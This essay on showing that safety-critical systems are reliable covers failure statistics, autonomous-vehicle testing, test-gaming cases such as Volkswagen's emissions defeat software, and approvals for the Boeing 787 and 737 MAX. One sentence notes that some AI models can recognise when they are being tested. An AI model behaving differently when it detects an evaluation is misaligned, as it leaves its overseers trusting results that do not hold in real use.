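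But engineers can remove a bug only after it appears, and the 23rd would appear about once in 10^14 inputs, a wait of around 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even if a system received only one input a minute and engineers could test it at 1,000 times normal speed, the last bug would take between 19 and 66 years to appear. These estimates assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data and that every fix works.

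Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine their outputs by vote. If the versions failed independently, three mediocre programs could form a very reliable system. Littlewood and Strigini report that experiments found some benefit, but much less than independence would give. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. The DC-10's three hydraulic systems had a different shared weakness, but their failures weren't independent either, so multiplying their failure rates was wrong.

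### What a clean record should lead people to believe

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian approach, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. They first consider an assessor with no useful prior knowledge, who sees a system run for *t₀* hours without a failure. For this assessor, the probability that it will run for a further *t* hours is:

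t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for *t₀* hours without failure has a 50:50 chance of running for another *t₀* hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has about a 99% chance of completing the next 10 hours, but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An assessor would need to have observed a billion failure-free hours to give the system even odds of running for another billion.

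Prior knowledge can help, but for very reliable systems it has to supply nearly all the confidence. In a simple case of their model, prior belief counts as *b* extra hours of failure-free running, which the formula adds to the *t₀* hours of testing. An assessor who tests for 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more without failure must start with a belief equivalent to 999,000 hours, so the test supplies only a thousandth of the total.

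So strong a belief is hard to justify. One possible basis is the development method's record. If the method has succeeded on all *n* previous projects, and the assessor had no other reason to trust it, the expected chance of success on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next system still has about an 8% chance of missing its target. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that resemblance.

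Regulators had adjusted to this limit by the early 1990s. Guidance for airliner software described good development and documentation practice instead of setting a numerical target for software errors, because the methods for estimating those errors were not trusted enough. Under British nuclear guidance, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to add separate safety systems.

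### Use that resembles the test

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the mix of inputs in future use must be "identical" to the mix in the operating record, not just similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, where it stops performing its safety function. The supplier's operating record leaves out maintenance sessions because they seem irrelevant to normal use. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail each time, however many failure-free hours the supplier has logged.

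A small difference between test conditions and actual use matters here because the untested condition always causes failure. If that condition occurs in one use in 1,000, the system's failure rate is at least one in 1,000, yet a million failure-free trials without it would have suggested a rate below 3 in a million.

People may also be wrong about which conditions matter. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer had tried to keep a piece of software from depending on satellite navigation signals, and assured assessors that it didn't. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. A service record from places with good reception would not have revealed the dependence.

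A literal demand for identical conditions would rule out nearly every practical use of a service record, since traffic, for example, changes from year to year. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant failure rate as a workable approximation in many settings. The question is usually how much a change in conditions could alter the result, and one way to find out is to break the record down.

Suppose a pedestrian detector completes 10,000 trials without a failure, 100 of them in heavy rain. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the overall failure rate, but 3% on the rate in heavy rain. In a city where half of all driving is in heavy rain, these results would be compatible with a failure rate of about 1.5%, or 50 times the overall bound. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose keeping a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as rain, wind and time of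 day. They tested the method on a detector that recognises people and vehicles. A single pooled failure rate hid both combinations where the detector performed poorly and combinations with little data.

However, each combination needs its own evidence, and the number of combinations grows as quickly as it does in scenario testing. The method also cannot separate out a condition that nobody thought to record.

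A record without failures is weak evidence of safety if failures can go unnoticed. For example, if a safety monitor makes an automated car brake and no crash follows, the log does not show whether the car would otherwise have crashed. Engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs that count a monitor's errors without separating needless interventions from missed dangers. They found that such logs can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessors try to use them cautiously.

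### Scenario types nobody has seen

A test record also provides some evidence about conditions it doesn't include. Statisticians call the total probability of everything absent from a sample its "missing mass". The usual estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the size of the sample. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed this method while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022).

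For example, a test fleet records 1,000 unusual encounters and sorts them by type. Of these, 988 belong to types that the fleet has met at least twice, such as a cyclist riding the wrong way. The other 12 are each the only example of their type. The Good-Turing estimate is 12/1,000, so there is about a 1.2% chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new type. If the fleet has one unusual encounter every 1,000 miles, it should expect a new type about once every 83,000 miles.

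This works because a record picked at random from the 1,000 has a 12 in 1,000 chance of being the only one of its type, in which case it would have been new to a fleet that had seen only the other 999. The next encounter follows 1,000 records instead of 999, so its chance of being new is about the same.

The estimate can be rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its mean squared error can reach about 0.6/n in the worst case. For 1,000 encounters, that is a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points, twice the estimate in the example. Errors tend to be smaller when most encounters belong to common types, but the estimate is least dependable when the missing mass is very small. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that the estimate's accuracy relative to the true value cannot be guaranteed without assumptions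 about how common the different types are.

The estimate also depends on how analysts define a type. If they group all encounters with animals together, a kangaroo will not count as new, even if the car's software has only encountered deer. The estimate gives the total probability of unseen types, but not what they are or how much harm they would do. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to types that a machine-learning system has encountered, but too few times to handle reliably. This is more useful to developers because one example of an overturned lorry may not be enough to train or test a system.

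Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that how the unseen hazards are distributed can matter more than how many miles a company drives. Two automated cars might each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, while the second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The companies test both cars for a billion miles and fix every problem they find.

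The first car will meet each kind of surprise about ten times, so by the end its developers will probably have fixed them all. The second will also have about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all will be of different kinds because their distribution has a heavy tail. Its developers will have fixed only about 1% of the possible kinds, and the car will still meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles. Developers could use the Good-Turing estimate to tell the two cars apart. About 990 of the second car's 1,000 surprises would be the only ones of their kind, so the estimated chance that its next surprise would be new is about 99%.

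Nobody has shown that road hazards follow the second pattern so closely, and some fixes work for many rare cases at once. A car that slows down for any object it cannot identify does not need a separate fix for each one. The evidence from software is better. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults each appeared only once in about 5,000 years of running. Removing one of those faults would barely change the failure rate, but together they could still matter to a company with thousands of machines.

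### An unchanged system

Developers normally fix the faults that testing reveals, so the system they release differs from the one they tested. Most fixes help, but a fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood points out that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix could do. He argues that the cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free running since the last fix. By that count, a product that changes every few weeks may never accumulate much running time. A later section covers how much evidence regulators discard at each software update.

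After a test finds a failure, an assessor can be even more cautious by keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the fix achieved nothing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, give figures for a claim that software has about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. An assessor who initially considers every failure rate equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure. After one failure, the total rises to 9,229. Restarting the count after the fix would require only another 4,602, however early the failure came.

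These figures depend on the assessor's starting belief, and "every failure rate equally likely" is a strong assumption. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to avoid such assumptions. Assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Many detailed starting beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer to the question being asked.

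Zhao and colleagues applied this to the RAND problem. Their imagined company aims for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and has a prior confidence *θ* that it has succeeded. It wants to be 95% confident that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. With no deaths in testing, the worst case puts probability *θ* exactly at the company's target rate, *ε*, and the rest just above the human rate, *p*. The number of miles needed is then approximately:

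n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. If the company starts out 90% confident, its odds are 9 to 1, and testing has to roughly double them to reach 19 to 1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. If it starts out 10% confident, it needs 476 million miles. At 50%, the formula gives about 273 million, close to the RAND figure.

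The method therefore gives some credit for good engineering before the road test, unlike Koopman's argument and the RAND calculation. For example, the company might have a simple backup system that stops the car safely and that engineers can check more thoroughly than the main driving software. But the reduction in road testing comes entirely from the 90% confidence that the company has met its own target, which road testing could not realistically confirm. By the rule of three, confirming it would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death. A heavy tail makes this confidence harder to justify, because a long list of fixed problems may be weak evidence about the risk that is left.

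The method is strict in other respects. Salako and Muhammad calculate that a conservative assessor may need 46,861 demands without a failure to support the claim about the next 46 demands, about ten times as many as under the "equally likely" assumption. With some starting beliefs, a single failure means that no amount of later success can support the claim. They also acknowledge that showing extremely high reliability is often still infeasible.

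Conservative inference allows some evidence gathered before a change to count after it. Suppose the company has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and wants to make the same claim in a second. If it is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, it needs no further testing. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if it is 99% confident of this, it needs about 19 million miles in the new city, and if it is 80% confident, about 170 million. The same figures apply to a new version of the software in the same city.

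The 170 million is more than the 69 million that the first city needed because the company has replaced its strong belief about the car itself with a weaker belief about how the two cities compare. If the company can also defend the strong belief in the new city, it should use that belief there.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) applies the approach to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. The assessor in this example is 80% confident, for each season, that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The claim being assessed is that the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident in this claim. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises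 that to about 89.9%, as much as about 120 more summer scenarios would.

More winter driving adds little because it cannot settle whether summer is worse. In the example, the 90% is based on a count of adverse scenarios, which make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. The count includes only scenarios listed as adverse, so it would miss a summer hazard that nobody had listed. The calculation also assumes that the car's software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

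### Systems tuned to the test

Designers who know a test in advance can improve their result without making the same improvement elsewhere, even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, introduced a "small overlap" crash test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with the outer quarter of its front end on the driver's side. Many manufacturers strengthened their cars in response.

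In 2016 the IIHS ran passenger's-side crash tests on seven small SUVs that had all earned its top rating of "good" in the driver's-side test. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a "good" rating on the passenger's side. Three others would have rated "acceptable", two "marginal", and the Toyota RAV4 "poor". Some manufacturers had reinforced only the side that the IIHS tested. There was a case for improving the driver's side first, since every car has a driver and many have no front passenger. The driver's-side ratings were still accurate, but a buyer who took them as a measure of protection for everyone in the front seats would have been wrong, and more driver's-side tests would not have corrected that mistake. The IIHS began rating passenger-side protection the following year.

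Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that used signals such as steering position, speed and how long the engine had been running to recognise an official emissions test. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the case public in September 2015, and Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

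Repeating the laboratory test could not have exposed the problem, because the cars would have passed every time. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test. European regulators have since added on-road driving to their emissions tests for new cars, with routes and traffic that vary between tests. Like the cars' software, some AI models can recognise that they are being tested, which a later section discusses.

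## How approval is extended to new designs by similarity

Few products that reach a regulator are entirely new. An airliner usually has a predecessor with millions of flights behind it, and a new hip implant resembles ones that surgeons already use. Regulators therefore let manufacturers rely partly on evidence about the older product and concentrate on what has changed. This saves testing and draws on experience with conditions that no engineer thought to test. But the older evidence applies only if the two products are alike in the ways that affect safety, and someone has to judge whether they are before the new one enters service.

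### Ways of claiming similarity

A manufacturer that changes an approved airliner can apply to amend its type certificate instead of seeking a new one. Under US rules, a significantly changed aircraft normally has to meet current standards, but parts can keep to older ones if the change does not affect them, or if meeting the current standard would be impractical or add little to safety. Boeing received its first approval for the 737 in 1967, and the 737 MAX entered service fifty years later under an amendment to the same certificate. Regulators can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a "light modification", but Downer points out in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that they can never define exactly what counts as light.

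When the FAA writes special conditions for a novel feature, it may reuse conditions from an earlier case. In 2007 it set nine for the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014), these were the same as the conditions for the Airbus A380's emergency-light batteries, although the batteries differed in layout and capacity.

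Most US medical devices that need a review before sale go through a process called 510(k). The maker has to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and either the same technology or technology that raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the technology differs, the maker must also provide evidence that the new device performs as well as the predicate. Many applications include no clinical trial.

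The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device, so small differences can build up along the chain. If each device failed 10% more often than its predicate, a difference most studies would be too small to detect, the eleventh device would fail about 2.6 times as often as the first. In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, through 95 devices and more than five decades. Its maker, DePuy, had recalled its ASR hips in 2010 because too many needed replacing. About 93,000 patients had received one by then.

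Standards for industrial and automotive electronics allow a similar argument, called "proven in use", for components. A developer can offer a component's service record in place of some of the usual development evidence if the component is unchanged, the new use resembles the old one, and users would have reported failures. The 787's batteries, discussed below, show what can go wrong when engineers reuse a failure rate without checking that the two uses are similar.

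### Why airliners are more reliable than tests can show

In *The Aviation Paradox*, the sociologist John Downer (2017) argues that similarity to earlier designs is the main reason anyone can know that a new airliner is safe. Regulators expect each critical system to fail less than once in a billion flight hours, a rate far too low for testing to demonstrate. On paper, engineers reach that figure by testing parts and multiplying the failure rates of independent copies.

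Downer doubts that such calculations can be accurate enough. Redundant systems may fail for the same reason, as the DC-10's hydraulic systems did. Tests may also differ from real use in ways that matter, and no procedure can confirm that engineers have found every such difference. To check that an engine can survive a bird strike, for example, engineers run it at full power and fire birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones lose moisture, but specialists still dispute what type of bird to use, how many to fire and at what speed. An error that would hardly matter in most engineering could invalidate a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

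Yet the predictions have mostly held up. Based on 1990s safety figures, a traveller would have had to take a flight every day for 19,000 years to have an even chance of dying in a crash. Downer's explanation is that regulators rely on the performance of earlier airliners rather than the process their paperwork describes. They satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and expect the new model to do about as well. He compares this to judging an army rifle by how often rifles of that model have jammed.

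Extending approval by similarity depends on three things. Service experience provides the failure rate and reveals rare problems that tests missed. Design stability, the industry's reluctance to adopt new shapes, materials and principles, keeps that experience relevant to the next model. Manufacturers put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades, even though both promised to save weight and fuel. Recursive practice, a term Downer takes from the historian Edward Constant, means investigating each failure and correcting the design. For example, after two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1954, investigators found that the fuselage had cracked at the corners of its openings, and later airliners had rounded windows.

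To predict a new airliner's reliability, regulators need only service experience from earlier airliners and a design that has changed little from theirs. But a predictable failure rate can still be high, as it would be for a design that always failed once in 10,000 hours. To make the rate low, engineers have to learn from failures and revise the design repeatedly. The lessons are often so specific, for instance to one arrangement of rivets, that a major redesign would make them useless.

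### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Concorde departed from the standard design in many ways. It cruised at more than twice the speed of other airliners, so it needed a different wing, heat-resistant alloys and a nose that tilted to let the pilots see the runway. Only 14 entered airline service. They made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003, and one crashed near Paris in July 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was roughly ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners, and that regulators should have refused to approve such an unfamiliar design.

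A single crash is weak evidence for that figure. An aircraft that crashed once in a million flights would still have about a 5% chance of at least one crash in 50,000. Concorde was probably less safe than its contemporaries, but one crash is too few to tell by how much. The hazard was not new in 2000, when debris from a burst tyre led to a ruptured fuel tank and a fire. Burst tyres had punctured a Concorde's tanks in 1979, so part of the failure was in how people used the experience they had.

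The record does support Downer's more basic point about small fleets. Concorde had no fatal accidents before the crash, but by the rule of three, even 50,000 flights without a crash would have been compatible with a rate of one crash in about 17,000 flights.

Nuclear reactors are in a similar position. About 400 commercial reactors existed in 2011. Downer estimates that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would be only a tenth of what is needed to demonstrate the reliability that the US regulator requires. Reactors also vary far more than airliners do. They use several cooling principles, each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt each plant to local earthquake and flood risks. Downer argues that nuclear regulators must actually predict reliability from tests and models, whereas aviation regulators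 only appear to do so.

After the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how much those reactors differed from others. Downer replies that if an accident at one plant is weak evidence about the rest, so are years without an accident there. He would put more effort into studying the consequences of a meltdown and preparing for one, and would reconsider building several reactors on one site.

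### How far the argument holds

Some historians of engineering think worries like Downer's about tests are overdone. As Constant put it, "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer accepts this for ordinary products, which can be useful without being nearly perfect. His argument concerns only systems whose makers claim failure is almost impossible.

A harder problem for Downer is that "design stability" can be interpreted to fit the facts. Slayton and Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composite airliners as a radical innovation, but Downer treats it as a cautious step because military aircraft had used composites first. If decades of use in a different kind of aircraft make a material familiar, it is hard to say in advance which innovations the theory warns against.

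The aviation record is also a weaker check on the calculations than it seems. Regulators derived the figure of one failure in a billion hours from a target of about one serious accident caused by system failures per ten million hours, which they divided among an assumed 100 dangerous failure conditions on each aircraft. A low crash rate can confirm the total without confirming the figure for any one system. The low rate is also partly due to pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, who catch many failures before they become accidents.

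Reactors differ only in degree. France built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs, and plants around the world share reports of faults in common parts such as pumps and valves. Engineers learn from this experience, but it doesn't include enough running time to support strong claims about how rare meltdowns are. Fifty identical reactors that ran for 40 years without a meltdown would show, at 95% confidence, only that meltdowns happen less than once in about 670 reactor-years.

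### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Engineers can still hold false beliefs about a familiar design after long service. On April 28, 1988, about 18 feet of cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the crew landed the aircraft. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, uses the case to define an "epistemic accident", one caused by an engineering belief that was false but that there were good reasons to hold.

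Boeing had divided the 737's skin into panels about 10 inches square, with straps between them to stop a tear from spreading. If the skin ruptured, Boeing expected a small flap to open and let the cabin pressure out safely. The design allowed for cracks up to 40 inches long, and engineers expected inspectors to find any fatigue crack well before it reached that length.

Boeing had tested the fuselage skin by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section to imitate debris from a broken engine, and the skin flapped open as intended. It had also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in the design goal, without producing a major crack. The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights, about 60% of the number in the test.

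But the test fuselage was new, properly glued and in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had always flown in warm, salty air. Its glue had not bonded properly, so salt water got between the sheets of aluminium, corroded them and put extra stress on the rivets. Cracks almost too small to see then formed at many rivet holes in a row. They suddenly joined into one crack far longer than 40 inches, and the straps did not stop it.

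Downer contrasts such accidents with the "normal accidents" described by the sociologist Charles Perrow, in which several minor faults combine in a way nobody could have foreseen, as at Three Mile Island. The same combination is unlikely to happen again, and it teaches engineers little about valves or warning lights. A false belief about metal affects every aircraft whose design relies on it, so the accident will probably recur until someone finds the cause, as it did when a second Comet broke up within months of the first. Once engineers understand the cause, they can correct the whole fleet. Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in innovative designs, which rely on more beliefs not yet tested in service.

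The NTSB, which investigated the Aloha accident, saw it differently and mainly blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage. The airline protested that it had complied with the FAA's requirements. Boeing already knew that the glue on early 737s could fail and had advised airlines to inspect the joints, but the FAA's 1987 order made inspections compulsory for only some joints. The false belief explains why the roof failed so suddenly, but not why nobody had found the cracks.

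Many accidents are mixed in this way, which makes the category hard to apply. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, suggests that the Fukushima accident was partly epistemic, because the plant's original flood defences reflected the best earthquake science of their day. He concedes that the case is weaker if operators have a duty to keep up with the science. The plant owner's 2008 tsunami estimates weaken it further.

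### The Boeing 787 batteries

In 2004 Boeing told the FAA it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries in the 787 for backup power and for starting the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Boeing classed battery smoke as a hazardous event, so it had to occur less than once in ten million flight hours.

The new battery cell had no service record, so its manufacturer, GS Yuasa, used the record of about 14,000 industrial cells with a similar structure and manufacturing process, none of which had failed. From that record, Boeing predicted that a cell would vent about once in ten million flight hours, according to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014).

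On January 7, 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston, and a mechanic found its battery on fire. Nine days later, a battery on an All Nippon Airways 787 vented during a flight in Japan. The crew made an emergency landing, and four people suffered minor injuries while evacuating by the slides. The 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours by then.

| | Prediction | First two events |
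|---|---|---|
| Flight hours per event | 10 million | Under 26,000 |
| Events expected in 52,000 hours | 0.005 | 2 |

The observed rate was therefore more than 380 times the prediction. Two events are a small sample, but even the lower end of a 95% range for the true rate is more than 40 times the prediction. A third battery vented in January 2014, when the fleet had flown nearly 250,000 hours.

Part of the error came from the estimate's confidence level, which the Japan Transport Safety Board reports was 60%. With no failures, that gives a rate less than a third as high as the rule of three gives at 95%. But even at 95%, the predicted rate would have been only about one event in three million hours. Most of the error must therefore have come from something else, probably the assumption that the industrial cells were a good guide to the new ones.

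GS Yuasa argued that the difference in chemistry between the two kinds of cell might change the effects of a failure but not its likelihood. The NTSB found no documented comparison of the demands placed on the cells or the environments they operated in. For example, only the aircraft's cells went through repeated changes of altitude.

Boeing also underestimated what would happen after a cell failed. In 2006 GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell of a battery to create a short circuit. The cell gave off smoke, but its neighbours did not vent. From this one test and the industrial record, Boeing concluded that a short circuit would stay within a single cell. In the Boston battery, the failure spread to all eight cells.

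The nail test had used an early version of the battery, below its maximum operating temperature and without the wire that connects its case to the aircraft. When Japanese investigators later repeated the test on three batteries, the failure spread in the two with the wire but not in the one without it. In American tests at the maximum temperature, it spread even without the wire. The battery was meant to operate with the wire connected and at temperatures up to that maximum.

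The case fits Downer's argument because the trouble came from a part with no real service history in airliners. It is less clearly an epistemic accident, because the NTSB found that the evidence for the key assumption was inadequate at the time. The guidance Boeing was following called for extra caution where data were limited, and neither the FAA's engineers nor the Boeing staff authorised to act for the FAA noticed that the assumption was unsupported.

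Investigators never established for certain why the cells short-circuited. Boeing added insulation between the cells and enclosed each battery in a steel box with a duct that carries smoke out of the aircraft. The box protects the aircraft whatever starts the failure, so safety depends much less on correctly estimating how often cells fail.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX belonged to an older family of aircraft than any other new airliner of its time. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, the approval process assumed that new 737s were largely the same as those already approved. But the MAX had larger engines, which Boeing had to mount further forward on the wings, and in some conditions the engines tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser,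 the small wing at the tail.

Boeing first intended MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016, after flight tests, the company extended the system to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect.

| | Original MCAS | Enlarged MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| When it could act | High-speed manoeuvres | Low speeds as well |
| Largest single movement of the stabiliser | 0.6° | 2.5° |
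| What could trigger it | Angle of attack and acceleration together | Angle of attack alone, from one sensor |

After the change, one faulty sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, could set off MCAS. The system could then act again each time the pilots corrected it.

In its hazard assessment, Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and it kept that rating after expanding the system. A major failure may happen as often as once in 100,000 flight hours, and it does not require the detailed analysis that might have drawn attention to the single sensor. Key FAA engineers did not know how much the system had expanded. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes oversight of MCAS as fragmented and refers to a plan at Boeing to downplay the system.

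The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the movement as a "runaway" stabiliser, a fault that 737 pilots already trained for, and would counter it within seconds. Boeing therefore saw no need for training on MCAS itself, Flying reports. It tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots faced none of the other warnings that a bad sensor reading sets off. Even so, one Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

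A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly while the pilots were also dealing with a stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that neither crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew on the same aircraft did make the expected response and switched off the stabiliser's motor, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help. But Boeing's safety assessment depended on nearly every crew responding as expected.

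FAA guidance had allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions without giving clear direction on the effect of several simultaneous alerts, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). Downer attributes the MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings, which would put them outside his category of epistemic accidents. They are still awkward for his theory because the 737's service record provided no evidence about MCAS, and the aircraft's familiarity made it easier for Boeing and the FAA to treat the new function as a minor change.

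The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, to act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and to leave the pilots enough control to overcome it. Pilots also had to train on it in a simulator.

The following month, Congress changed the certification rules in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates approval of critical design features to a manufacturer's staff. Under the act, the FAA must also require new safety assessments for significant changes to existing designs, covering the effects on the whole aircraft and using realistic pilot response times. In August 2024, the FAA tightened its general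 rule on system safety, including its treatment of faults that stay hidden until something else fails. A committee had proposed much of that revision in 2002, and Boeing had used the draft as guidance for the 787.

The act also barred the FAA from approving new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for ranking and explaining alerts to the crew, which the 737 lacks. Boeing had not finished certifying two more 737 versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, by then. It argued that pilots who moved between versions would be safer if the cockpits were alike. Congress exempted the two versions on condition that the whole MAX fleet received other safety improvements.

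## How operating procedures cope with events nobody foresaw

Until 1979, emergency procedures at nuclear plants were mostly event-based. Each covered a particular accident, such as a loss of feedwater or a broken coolant pipe, so operators had to identify the accident before they could choose a procedure. If they misidentified it, correctly following the procedure they chose could make the accident worse.

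### Three Mile Island

At 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Without that water, the steam generators could not carry enough heat away from the reactor, and the pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve at the top of the pressuriser, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, opened and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. An indicator light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

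Emergency pumps started automatically and injected water into the reactor. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and the operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut back the flow. They expected a leak to make both the pressure and the water level fall, but this leak was at the top of the pressuriser, so the pressure fell while the level rose. The crew did not treat the accident as a loss of coolant until much of the core was already damaged, and about half of the core melted.

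The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that mechanical malfunctions started the accident and human errors made it much worse. But those errors followed from the operators' training, which, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* by the local campaign group TMIA, helped turn a minor event into a dangerous one.

A valve similar to the one at Three Mile Island had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there had also cut back the emergency water because the pressuriser level was rising. The reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, but nobody passed the lesson on to the Three Mile Island crew.

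After the accident, US regulators had reactor owners reanalyse accidents and rewrite their emergency procedures. According to NRC's *Task I.C Operating Procedures*, the regulator also analysed selected events itself to test the methods reactor vendors were using to develop the new procedures.

### Starting from symptoms

The new procedures were symptom-based, which means that operators start from measured conditions, whatever caused them. In the guidelines that Westinghouse developed for its reactors, operators monitor six critical safety functions, in this order of priority:

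1. Keeping the nuclear chain reaction shut down
2. Cooling the core
3. Removing heat through the steam generators
4. Protecting the reactor vessel from cracking
5. Keeping the containment building intact
6. Keeping the right amount of water in the reactor system

Each function has a short decision tree that ends in a colour. Red means the function is under extreme threat, orange that the threat is severe, yellow that something is abnormal, and green that nothing is wrong. If a tree ends in red, operators leave the procedure they are following and work to restore that function. If two trees end in red, they start with the function higher on the list.

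The tree for removing heat begins with the water level in the steam generators. If at least one has enough water, operators then check for lesser problems, such as excessive steam pressure. If none does, they check whether enough feedwater is flowing in to refill them. If it isn't, the tree ends in red.

Operators then try to restore the flow with the backup pumps, the main pumps and finally the low-pressure pumps that normally supply the main ones. If the steam generators are almost dry, operators cool the reactor directly by opening its relief valves and pumping in cold water, a method called "bleed and feed". They do not need to know why the feedwater stopped, because a broken pump, a burst pipe and a valve left closed after maintenance all lead to the same procedure.

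A tree of this kind would probably have helped at Three Mile Island. Operators check core cooling by comparing the temperature of the reactor's water with its boiling point at the current pressure. The crew's instruments showed that the water had reached its boiling point, which was dangerous whatever the level in the pressuriser.

Operators using symptom-based procedures still need to diagnose faults. Westinghouse plants have separate procedures for leaks, broken steam pipes and burst steam generator tubes, because operators can recover faster if they know what is wrong. Operators choose among these procedures by checking symptoms, and the safety functions provide a backup if they choose the wrong one.

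### What the procedures assume

The National Research Council notes that emergency procedures typically apply only while operators can monitor a nuclear reactor's pressure and water level and both remain within acceptable ranges. When core damage is imminent, US operators switch to severe accident guidelines, and command passes from the control room to the director of a technical support centre. In 2014 operators practised for such accidents only in tabletop exercises, because the available simulators could not model a damaged core.

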